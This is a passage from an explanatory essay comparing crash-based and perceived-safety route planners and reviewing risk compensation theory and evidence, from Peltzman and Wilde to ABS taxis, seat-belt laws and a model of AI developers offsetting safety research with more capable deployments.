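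Parkinson and colleagues then collected 3,669 ratings of 494 Huddersfield images from volunteers. The correlation between the predicted class and the average rating was 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, streets in the low-risk class averaged 3.38, neutral ones 3.00 and high-risk ones 2.94. Disagreement among raters explains part of the low correlation. Two people rating the same image differed by 1.17 points on average, so even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.74 with this number of ratings. A different version of the system had done 44% better on the standard test images, but its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was only 0.25, so a developer who relied on the test score would have overestimated the improvement for pedestrians.

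The effect on routes was modest too. Across 3,000 simulated journeys, the typical walk under 1 km didn't change in length or in its share of low-risk streets. On Manchester walks of 3 to 6 km, a median detour of 2.7% gave 12.8% more low-risk route. On a 5 km walk, that detour is about 135 metres, or less than two minutes.

The same classifier is used to choose the routes and to score them, and people's own ratings suggest a small improvement. High-risk streets make up less than 2% of either network, so the planner mostly swaps neutral streets for low-risk ones, which people rated only 0.38 points higher. If an eighth of the walk improves by that much, the average rating for the whole walk rises by about 0.05 points. The ratings came from Huddersfield, so this estimate is only a rough guide to Manchester.

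### How much time riders would give up

Ito and colleagues surveyed 746 people in the Netherlands to estimate how much extra travel time cyclists would accept for a route that feels safer. Each person chose between two commuting routes 15 times. Each route had a photograph of Rotterdam from a cyclist's viewpoint, a travel time of 8, 11 or 14 minutes, and one to three traffic lights. The researchers scored the photographs with the Berlin model, on a scale anchored at −2 (very unsafe) and +2 (very safe). On average, riders would accept 64 extra seconds of travel for one more unit of perceived safety.

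A full unit is a big change, since the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6. An improvement of that size is worth about 38 seconds. The distribution behind the average is also lopsided. The statistical model assumes that everyone would give up some time and a few people a lot, and its published parameters imply that the median rider would accept only about 27 seconds. Recreational cyclists valued safety most. People who said they disliked cycling cared less about safety than people who liked cycling, so a calmer route may not win over reluctant cyclists.

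The score also overlaps with other things people like. Its estimated effect on choices fell from 0.60 to 0.14 when the researchers accounted for how much of each photograph showed greenery, bike lanes and other visible features. The remaining effect could partly reflect beauty, cleanliness or apparent neighbourhood wealth, which they didn't measure.

They suggest using this time value in cost-benefit analysis. If 1,000 cyclists a day use a route, a one-unit improvement in how safe it feels would count as 17.8 hours of saved travel time a day. The figure would be the same even if the change caused more injuries, so a city would have to count those separately.

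Choices on real streets look different from those in the survey. *Safety and bicycle route choice* (2024) analysed about 4,000 trips by some 170 people in Dresden, together with accident records and diaries of critical incidents. High accident risk slightly discouraged riders from taking a route, but perceived safety had no significant influence. However, the study measured perceived safety by where people reported incidents, and busy routes produce more reports. *Explicit safety indicators in bicycle route choice modelling*, by Łukawska, Chou and colleagues, says the Dresden researchers offered this explanation. Cyclists on real streets may also lack a calmer alternative, whereas the survey always offered one. The Dresden result is a reason to doubt that people would ride the extra 64 seconds, but it doesn't show that feelings are irrelevant.

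Łukawska and colleagues had a much larger sample of 134,169 trips in Copenhagen. They estimated the expected crashes on each stretch of road and added them up along each route. The routes people chose averaged 5.1 expected crashes per 100,000 trips, compared with 6.5 on the alternatives. But the chosen routes were also much shorter, at 3.2 km against 4.6 km, and were slightly more dangerous per kilometre. Cyclists would go 25% to 38% further to avoid stretches with the highest rates of near-crashes, but such stretches were rare, and expected crashes had little influence on choices overall. So riders seem to reduce their risk mainly by taking short routes, and a planner that knows where crashes happen might reduce it further.

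### Planners that minimize estimated crashes

Crashes are too rare to show the current risk on every street, so a University of British Columbia (UBC) route planner for drivers uses near misses. UBC's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers* describes how ten drones filmed traffic in central Athens, recording the position, speed and acceleration of vehicles. The researchers then used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of rare, severe events from milder ones. The planner adds up the risk along a route according to how long a driver is exposed to it.

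Ghoul, Sayed and Fu (2023), in *Real-time safest route identification*, tested their route planner on a grid of 102 intersections. The safest routes were on average 22% safer than the fastest ones and took 11% longer. In 23% of cases, the safest route was also the fastest. The 22% is a difference in estimated risk, so it is subject to any error in estimating crashes from near misses. Few cities have drones overhead to collect the data, so the researchers hope to use cameras and data from autonomous vehicles instead. The planner doesn't cover cyclists or pedestrians yet.

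Castells-Graells, Salahub and Pournaras (2019), in *On cycling risk and discomfort*, built a route planner for cyclists in central Zürich from 1,305 police-reported accidents. They estimated how much people cycled on each street from public GPS traces. Only 5% of the traces stated the means of transport, so they assumed that the rest were spread over the streets in the same way as bicycles. They smoothed the accidents into a continuous map of risk, which can spread danger from one street to a parallel street that has none. They counted a severe injury six times as much as a light one. They gave deaths the same weight as severe injuries because there were only five deaths, although official compensation would have made a death count 20 times as much as a light injury.

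A crash-based planner can therefore be wrong about the risk it minimizes. But better data would correct that error, whereas better data on how streets look would only improve a photograph-based planner's predictions of how safe people feel.

### Two routes and two answers

Suppose a cyclist can take either of two routes. All the figures are invented.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of route | 3.0 km separated track | 2.6 km of side streets and one short stressful link |
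| Highest LTS | 1 | 3 |
| Crashes along the way, per million trips | 3.0 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04 |
| Crashes at particular places, per million trips | 12 driveways × 0.2 = 2.4 | Stressful link: 0.3 |
| Total per million trips | 3.3 | 1.34 |

A stress-based planner picks route A, where the stress level never goes above 1. A crash-based planner picks route B, because A's 12 driveways alone add more crashes than there are on all of B. If A had two driveways instead of 12, it would have 1.3 crashes per million trips and both planners would pick it.

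These totals don't account for how severe the crashes are. If the average crash on B were more than about 2.5 times as severe as one on A, A would have less expected harm. That is possible, since cars usually turn into driveways slowly.

Adding up how safe each street feels, instead of rating a route by its worst link, doesn't solve the problem, because the total still leaves out the driveways. Suppose a planner used the walking planner's weights, and B's stressful link were 100 metres long. If all the other streets looked low-risk, A's weighted length would be 3.0 km and B's would be 2.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.8 km, so the planner would choose B. If B's side streets looked neutral instead, B's weighted length would be 5.3 km and the planner would choose A.

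Newer versions of LTS would mostly still rate A as less stressful than B. The criteria for stretches of road have changed several times, most recently in 2022, but those for intersections date from 2012 except for a proposal on roundabouts, according to the Coalition for Responsible Transportation Priorities, a Californian group. Fort Worth rates separated lanes by the type of separation, the number of car lanes and the speed limit. Madison puts all protected lanes at level 2. Boston's *Bicycle Level of Traffic Stress Table* (2020) adds a level for "conflict factors" such as commercial uses, schools and pick-up zones. Washington State's transport department, WSDOT (2023), lists frequent driveways among the features that raise stress, although the example in its later guide, WSDOT (2026), scores a street by sidewalk width, number of lanes, speed limit and traffic volume. Even if driveways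 raised A by a level, A would be at level 2 and B at level 3.

Routing software can introduce its own distortions. Conveyal's *Cycling Level of Traffic Stress* explains that its tool gives every street at a junction without signals the highest stress level of any street there, so a cycle path that crosses a level 4 road becomes level 4 on both sides of the crossing. This accounts for dangerous main roads, but a driveway with a few slow cars would presumably not raise the rating.

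The crash-based planner has trouble with driveways too. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions of a planner, distinguishing a rate of 3.3 crashes per million trips from 1.34 would take about 9.5 million trips on each route, or 26 years at 1,000 trips a day. So the planner has to use the average rate for many other driveways, and that average will be wrong for a supermarket exit if most of the others belong to houses.

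### What photographs leave out

A photograph can show a driveway but not how often cars turn across it. *When Feeling Safe Becomes Risky* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that photographs also leave out traffic speed, noise and how closely cars pass. In the paper's virtual-reality experiment, greenery widened the gap between how safe people felt and the risk they faced. The Rotterdam survey found that riders prefer greener routes, and the Berlin model tends to give those routes higher safety scores. A planner that follows such scores may therefore send people to the streets where they are most likely to miss a danger.

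The walking planner also ignores time of day, using the same score at noon and at midnight, even though evening walks were part of the reason for building it. Video would capture more of the traffic, but a video of one ride shows only the cars that happened to be there. In *Assessing the Feasibility of a Video-Based Conversational Chatbot Survey*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people rides filmed on nine New York streets and had a chatbot ask about their impressions, but only 16 people completed the pilot.

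Scores can also reflect prejudice about neighbourhoods. People comparing photographs of places they have never visited must judge mostly by appearance, and may rate a street as less safe because it looks poor. The model then applies that judgment across a whole city, and the route planner presents it as safety advice. Parkinson and colleagues publish scores for individual streets instead of ranking neighbourhoods, because rankings can stigmatize the people who live there. This avoids an official list of bad areas, but anyone who maps the street scores can still see which areas score poorly.

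Advice to avoid a street could be self-fulfilling. Parkinson and colleagues warn that steering walkers away from a street leaves fewer people to keep an eye on it, which could make it feel less safe and perhaps be less safe. In their system, emptiness helped put a street in the high-risk class, so new photographs of a deserted street might lower its score further. Nobody has measured whether this happens. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which streets to improve, as well as to help people avoid them.

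### Routes that people refuse

The best argument for choosing routes by how safe they feel is that a safer route doesn't protect cyclists who won't ride it. Castells-Graells and colleagues found a similar problem in Zürich. Their planner has a setting from 0, which minimizes discomfort, to 1, which minimizes risk. Above about 0.4, risk hardly fell any further while discomfort rose sharply, and they expected cyclists to find those routes highly undesirable. Discomfort there meant distance and hills rather than fear, but cyclists can just as easily reject a route because it frightens them.

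In the invented example, suppose everyone accepts route A, but people who refuse route B ride on a main road with 5 crashes per million trips. If a share q accepts B, recommending it leads to 1.34q + 5(1 − q) crashes per million trips, which is lower than A's 3.3 only if q is more than about 46%. Comfortable routes may also attract new cyclists and so add to the safety in numbers that TU Dresden (2024) describes.

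This is a reason to estimate what riders will tolerate, and LTS and photograph scores can help. A planner could use those estimates without maximizing comfort, by ruling out the routes a particular rider would refuse and then choosing the one with the least expected harm from the rest. An adult who tolerates level 3 would get B, and a child would get A unless the city calmed B's one stressful link.

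## Why people take more risk when protected: the theory

People may ride differently on two routes, but a planner that compares the expected harm on each treats their riding as the same. Risk compensation might lead a cyclist who feels protected to ride faster, look around less or bring a child along. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists in 2000, James Hedlund described risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" extra safety by acting more riskily. The main theories differ on how much of the extra safety people will use up, so they have different implications for designing systems that make people feel safer.

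### Risk as a price

In 1966, American regulators began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels and other protective features in new cars. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and found no reduction. He argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, and that drivers had responded by taking more risks.

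Peltzman treated risky driving like anything else that people buy. Drivers want speed and thrills, which he called "driving intensity", and they accept a higher chance of dying to get it. Suppose that driving faster saves ten minutes and adds a two-in-a-million chance of death. If a seat belt halves that chance, some drivers who didn't think ten minutes were worth the risk will now speed up. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that these drivers aren't being irrational. They are responding to the lower risk of speeding.

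By the same reasoning, people take more care when they are less protected. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib, recalls driving at 65 to 70 mph when his young daughter asked to unbuckle her seat belt and fetch a book from the back. He and his wife let her, but he slowed to 55 and watched the road more carefully until she was done.

Henderson also explains why the theory doesn't predict how large the response will be. When bread gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, but they may still spend less on bread in total. In the same way, safer cars can lead to riskier driving and still reduce deaths. Under Peltzman's theory, riskier driving could offset a little of the protection, all of it or more than all of it. Drivers also gain something from the added risk, such as a shorter journey, which a count of deaths doesn't include.

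In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but said that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the effect. However, at least one critic, Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected his account of how drivers behave as well as his statistics.

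### Risk as a thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought that people would take enough extra risk to cancel out all the protection. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, meaning the amount of risk that people are willing to accept in return for the benefits of taking it.

ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. People keep comparing the risk they perceive with their target level. When a road feels safer than they require, they speed up or pay less attention, and when it feels more dangerous, they take more care. People eventually notice the number of accidents their driving produces and adjust how much risk they perceive. Because this takes time, the accident rate can fluctuate, but on average it returns to the target, just as a slow heating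 system keeps a house at the chosen temperature.

One of the encyclopaedia's examples is a cigarette half as deadly as an ordinary one. If smokers limited their smoking only out of concern for their health, they would smoke twice as many and die at the same rate. Wilde therefore expected lasting gains only from measures that make people want less risk, such as rewards for driving without accidents.

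His claim is about accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, not per kilometre. If drivers respond to a better road by going 25% faster, and their risk per hour stays the same, their risk per kilometre falls by 20%. So a fall in deaths per kilometre doesn't by itself refute the theory.

In his book *Risk*, John Adams similarly argued that everyone has a "risk thermostat" and will offset any safety measure that doesn't change its setting, for example by driving faster once engineers have straightened a bend. He added that past experience affects how people judge costs and benefits, so two drivers can respond differently to the same bend. In *Hard facts and erratic people*, Adams (1997) also distinguished risks that people perceive directly, as when climbing a tree or driving a car, from those they know about only through science. Everyone manages directly perceived risks themselves.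 This seems to describe a cyclist among cars better than a patient reading a chatbot's advice about a drug.

| | Peltzman | Wilde and Adams |
|---|---|---|
| What people aim for | The best mix of safety and other things they want | A level of risk they find acceptable |
| Response to protection | More risk-taking, by an amount that varies | More risk-taking until the perceived risk is back at the target |
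| Lasting effect on harm | It may fall, stay the same or rise | None, unless people keep misjudging the risk |
| How to reduce harm | Better protection can work | Make people want less risk |

The thermostat theory makes the bolder prediction, but it is hard to test. Vrolix notes that Wilde didn't explain in detail how people set their target level of risk or how researchers could measure it. If deaths fall permanently after a new safety rule, a defender of the theory can always suggest that the target fell too.

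### How protection and behaviour combine

Suppose a safety measure reduces the harm from each unit of risky behaviour by a share r, and people respond by increasing that behaviour by a share b. The total harm is then multiplied by

(1 − r) × (1 + b)

If protection cuts harm per unit by 40% (r) and people take 10% more risk (b), harm is multiplied by 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, so it falls by 34%. The measure backfires when b is greater than r / (1 − r), which is 67% in this case. Wilde's theory predicts that people will end up exactly at that break-even point. For the safer cigarette, r is 50%, so the break-even point is smoking twice as many cigarettes.

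The offset is the share of the expected benefit that people lose by taking more risk, and it equals b × (1 − r) / r. In the example, it is 15%.

So far, the formula assumes that people feel exactly as much safer as they are. But people can respond only to the reduction in risk they perceive, while harm depends on the actual reduction. If a system makes people feel 40% safer but actually makes them only 5% safer, and they again take 10% more risk, harm is multiplied by 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, a 4.5% increase.

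| Case | Real reduction (r) | Extra risk-taking (b) | Change in harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 40% | 0% | −40% | 0% |
| Feels 40% safer and is | 40% | 10% | −34% | 15% |
| Full compensation | 40% | 67% | None | 100% |
| Feels 40% safer but isn't | 5% | 10% | +4.5% | 190% |

The error does much more harm if people regulate risk like a thermostat. People who feel 40% safer would take 67% more risk, and harm would rise by 58% (0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58). The encyclopaedia allows for this, since a thermostat with a faulty thermometer keeps a house at the wrong temperature. Wilde expected accidents to correct people's mistakes over time, but that correction is weak where serious harm is rare. A commuter can cross the junction for ten years without learning its risk.

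People who don't notice a protection have no reason to take more risk, so they keep its whole benefit. This would be true of riders whose route planner avoids streets with many driveways without making them feel any safer. Vrolix describes a more general theory by Dieter Klebelsberg, in which traffic becomes safer when objective safety improves more than people's sense of safety, and more dangerous when the reverse happens.

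The formula requires measuring behaviour in a unit where doubling the behaviour doubles the harm. Driving 10% faster doesn't count as b = 10%, because harm rises faster than speed. The reduction r may also apply only to some of the people at risk. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if drivers take 10% more risk, harm to pedestrians rises by 10%. If pedestrians suffered a fifth of the original harm, total harm in the example would fall by 25% instead of 34%.

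### A model in which safety work backfires

In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell built a simple model in which sensible people who are given more protection take so much extra risk that they end up less safe than before. His example is an AI developer deciding how capable a system to deploy, when the system might cause a catastrophe that kills everyone.

C stands for how capable the system is or how widely the developer deploys it, and S for the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The probability of survival is

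P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it for any given capability. If there is a catastrophe, the developer's payoff is 0. Otherwise it is C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI. The developer therefore chooses C to maximize

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The derivative with respect to C is e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S). Setting it to zero gives C = S − k, and putting that back into the survival formula gives

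P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If S is no greater than k, the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives.

With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If researchers doubled the safety work to S = 4 and C stayed at 1, survival would rise to 0.78. But the developer would raise C to 3, and survival would fall to 0.47, so the increase in C would offset about 178% of the gain from the safety work. This choice makes sense by the developer's own standards, because its expected payoff would rise from 1.21 to 1.89. It would be accepting a lower chance of survival in exchange for a better outcome if it survives.

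The result depends on k, because the developer always picks C so that C + k equals S. Doubling the safety work therefore doubles C + k. If k is positive, C has to more than double, which raises C/S and lowers the chance of survival. If k is zero, C doubles and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. This looks like Wilde's thermostat, although the developer has no target level of risk. If k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, more safety work raises the chance of survival.

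Aviation is a more concrete example of a positive k. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so hardly anyone would die in a crash. Early improvements in safety can therefore increase deaths by leading more people to take up an activity. Joe Carlsmith suggested in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people might likewise respond to unsafe AI systems by not using them.

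Flying later became very safe because passengers can gain only a limited amount from more reckless flying. Trammell's model gives the same result if C has a maximum. The table shows the chance of survival with k = 1 when C has no limit, when C is limited to 1, and when C has no limit and the developer believes the safety work is twice as effective as it is.

| Safety work (S) | No limit on C | C limited to 1 | Developer overestimates safety |
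|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

With the limit, raising S from 2 to 4 increases survival from 0.61 to 0.78, because the developer can't trade the extra safety for more capability. A limit can come from a law, the cost of building a more capable system, or a lack of demand for one.

In the last column, a falsely reassured developer acts as if S were doubled and chooses C = 2S − k. At S = 2, it deploys C = 3 and thinks the chance of survival is 0.47, when it is 0.22. A developer who instead thought the safety work was half as effective as it is would deploy nothing at S = 2, and everyone would survive. So for someone who cares only about survival, the best safety work is work that people underestimate.

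Trammell expected most safety work to be only partly offset. The model assumes that the developer sees the safety work before choosing C and can respond fully, but in practice people take time to respond, and they are safer until they do.

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) describes another way safety measures can backfire, even if no one feels safer. If a rock climber is certain to fall eventually, chalk on her hands only means she falls from higher up. The paper's concern is that safety measures could likewise delay an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. But this applies only if failure is inevitable, since a climber who could reach the top with chalk would have good reason to use it.

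### When compensation should be large

Hedlund proposed four questions, summarized by Vrolix, for predicting whether people will respond to a safety measure: do they notice it, does it affect them, do they have a reason to change their behaviour, and are they free to do so? If any answer is no, there should be little or no compensation.

Antilock brakes meet these conditions much better than airbags do. A driver can feel the brakes working on every wet road and can use them to follow other cars more closely. An airbag does nothing noticeable until a crash. The transport researcher Rune Elvik therefore expected people to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make injuries less severe.

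Elvik also expected more compensation where people had already been taking care because of the danger. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when it is widened, but those who never slowed down have less caution to give up. In Trammell's model, too, compensation is strong when fear keeps people far below the amount of risky activity they would otherwise choose, and weak when they are already close to it. He suggests this is why racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary motorists. A little more speed can win a race but saves only a minute or two on the way to work.

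So compensation should be large when people notice the protection, gain from taking more risk, and have been holding back out of fear. A route planner that labels a street "safe" for a nervous cyclist in a hurry meets all three conditions, while one that changes the route without comment doesn't meet the first. People may also respond by checking the system less, which takes no extra effort and can be just as dangerous.

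### Whether AI developers compensate

Trammell's example of compensation in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes a given model more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

One reply to Trammell was that developers may not be holding back enough for this to matter. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, as fast as they can, better safety methods can't speed them up much, so the safety benefit remains. According to the same reply, developers might show real restraint one day, but much safety research would still help by giving everyone a similar picture of the risk, since the greatest danger comes from whichever developer worries least.

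Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time, but he thought there was a good chance this would change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. That is plausible, so the same safety research could help now and be offset later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses recent proposals for such restraint, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the growth of capabilities and use the time to work on safety.

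Competition gives developers who fall behind another reason to take risks. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled companies that trade safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that in this model, rivals can turn a safety breakthrough entirely into better performance and leave the risk unchanged. Safety work helps most when companies are so careless that they are already near their maximum performance, which is the same condition as Trammell's limit on C.

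The two models differ on how often safety work makes things worse. In Trammell's model, it does so whenever k is positive and C is far from its limit. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because in the competition model it requires both a breakthrough that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. In Trammell's basic formula, safety work also helps at every level of capability. Developers would have less reason to push ahead if they knew that their safety methods worked on today's systems but would fail on much more capable ones.

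Competing states may also take more risk when technology becomes safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rival states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, this response will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

Beliefs matter in these races too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. Those who believe safety is easy to achieve think they need to devote less computing power to it. Increasing the computing power for both doesn't always make systems safer, because more capable systems can be harder to make safe. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that each 1% gain in performance makes the system about 2% less safe. Doubling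 the computing power for both then cuts a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%.

Competitors may also pay little attention to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but made them more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied. People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60% or 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. If real developers behaved like this, reducing the risk from 90% to 60% would not make them much more likely to choose unsafe development. But the participants risked only their own winnings in a short game, which is very different from a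 company risking a catastrophe for everyone.

No one can yet quantify r for AI safety research because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much such research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Developers who release a more capable model because they trust their safety methods are therefore relying on their own sense of how much those methods reduce the risk, which could be too high or too low.

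Trammell suggests combining safety work with a limit on capabilities, or using tests of AI models to correct developers who underestimate the risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. In Gan's version, a company that reaches the limit slows down just enough to stay within it. Better safety research then lets the company speed up again, much as with Wilde's thermostat, except that a regulator sets the target. Fixing the share of computing power for capability research would instead keep development dates the same and let the risk fall if the safety research works, but it would offer less protection if the research turned out to be weak.

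A limit on risk also depends on correct estimates of the risk. If assessors believed safety work was twice as effective, in the sense of Trammell's model, as it really is, a company that seemed to be at the limit of 1% a month would actually be at about 2%. Over a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 21% instead of 11%.

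## How much of the protection people give back: the evidence

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure the offset for half a century. Most of them have studied drivers, because road deaths and injuries are common enough to analyze statistically. Maheshri and Winston argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that all three of the usual approaches have serious limitations. National totals mix the effect of a safety measure with the effects of everything else that changed in the same years. In records of individual drivers, the people who chose the safer car may differ from those who didn't. In controlled settings, people may not drive as they normally do.

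### Predicted and actual deaths

Peltzman's 1975 study relied mainly on national totals. He estimated how the American death rate had depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers before the new rules, then predicted the rate for later years without them. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required devices, so the actual rate should have been about a sixth below his prediction, but he found no such gap. In the interview by Peltzman and Strong, he recalls that his research assistant looked for a benefit from the rules and found none, and that only further investigation pointed to a change in driving as the explanation.

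His evidence for riskier driving, as Econlib summarizes it, was that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians and motorcyclists. A padded instrument panel doesn't protect pedestrians, so it could only increase pedestrian deaths by changing how people drive. But these deaths can also rise for other reasons, such as more people riding motorcycles. Robertson adjusted the model for how often cars and motorcycles were involved and removed variables that he thought distorted it. The results then suggested that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians.

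Another critic, in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. This is a serious problem because his conclusion depends on the difference between predicted and actual deaths. A prediction one-sixth too low would have hidden the entire expected benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used national figures over time. It found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it.

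### Taxis with better brakes

Researchers in Munich avoided many of these problems by running a randomized trial, described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They studied anti-lock brakes (ABS), which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so the driver can still steer. While ABS was still rare, they randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without it to test Wilde's prediction that it wouldn't reduce accidents in the long run, because it doesn't change how much risk people accept. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

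An analysis of past crashes had predicted that ABS in every German car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. Evans (1998) recounts in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that Munich taxis with and without ABS had about the same crash rate. The researchers who compared the taxis identified six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. The taxis with ABS probably still did less harm overall, because the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent. The drivers therefore probably didn't compensate fully, even though the crash rates were about the same.

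Evans also studied seven General Motors models that had no ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. He didn't know how far people drove, so he compared crashes on wet roads, where ABS should help most, with crashes on dry ones. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 wet crashes and 3,118 dry ones, a ratio of 0.186. The cars without it had 1,219 and 4,865, a ratio of 0.251. The ratio was 26% lower with ABS. Part of that difference also appeared in other cars from the same two model years, and adjusting for it left a reduction of 18%. Across five states, the reduction was 10%.

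The kinds of crashes changed too. On wet roads, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind needn't mean that drivers with ABS took more risks, since a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room. Crashes with pedestrians fell by 22% relative to other crashes, and rollovers rose by 39%. More rollovers could mean that people drove faster, or that drivers who once skidded straight ahead could now steer off the road.

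Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* calls anti-lock brakes (ABS) a prime example of a safety prediction that failed because drivers adapted. Direct observations of driving only partly support this. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) cites evidence that taxi drivers with ABS followed other cars more closely. But when the American road safety regulator NHTSA recorded the speeds of passing cars, it found no sign that ABS had changed how people drove. In another NHTSA study on real roads, drivers with ABS didn't drive faster, or accelerate or brake harder, than other drivers, although earlier test-track studies had suggested they would.

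Some drivers may not have known how to use antilock brakes (ABS). A survey by the British transport research organization TRL found that drivers with ABS reported fewer accidents the more they knew about it. Men up to 55 who knew little about ABS had about as many accidents as men without it. A driver who pumps the pedal out of habit loses some of the benefit without taking any extra risk.

### Seat-belt laws

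Seat-belt laws provide much more data, because American states introduced them in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav compared belt use and deaths across the country from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths of people outside cars, mainly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can't protect.

Cohen and Einav looked at the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws and found no significant effect on deaths outside cars. In a simple comparison, states and years with more belt use had more of these deaths, which some earlier researchers took as evidence that drivers compensate for wearing belts by driving less carefully. But people may also buckle up because the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

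Cohen and Einav's estimate does not rule out a small rise in deaths outside cars. The 95% interval runs from a 0.28% fall to a 0.20% rise in those deaths for each 1% increase in belt use. If the top of that range is right, raising belt use from 68% to 90%, the federal goal at the time, would add about 280 deaths a year to the roughly 5,000 outside cars. They estimated that the same increase would save 1,500 to 3,000 people inside cars. Even in this pessimistic case, the extra deaths outside cars would be less than a fifth of the number of lives saved inside them.

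Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, using data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. In one analysis, the reduction grew from about 5% in the first year to almost 9% after four or more years. Wilde's theory predicts that it would shrink as drivers gradually returned to their old level of risk. Deaths outside cars didn't change significantly in most of the models. However, when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four models showed a rise in these deaths after states moved to stricter enforcement.

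The laws still saved fewer lives than laboratory tests would suggest. Belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash. In a typical state, 30% of people wore belts before the law, and Cohen and Einav found that strict enforcement added about 22 percentage points. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and everyone has the same risk of crashing, deaths inside cars should fall by

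1 − (1 − 0.45 × 0.52) / (1 − 0.45 × 0.30) ≈ 11%

The actual reduction of 5% to 9% is between a fifth and a half smaller than expected. Some of the shortfall could come from drivers taking more risks that harm only people in cars, such as speeding on an empty highway. But cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and they have fewer fatal crashes to begin with, so the law would save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drove differently.

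When the Canadian province of Newfoundland began to enforce its seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers measured speed, following distance, turns in front of oncoming cars and stopping at amber lights in both provinces. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that people in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways. A 1994 experiment did find that people drove faster and less carefully with a belt on, so compensation can happen, but it seems to be small among ordinary drivers who have to wear one.

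### Airbags and the people who buy them

Winston and colleagues studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when people could still choose whether to buy a car with airbags. Of these drivers, 271 switched to a car with airbags and 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers were probably trading the extra safety for faster trips.

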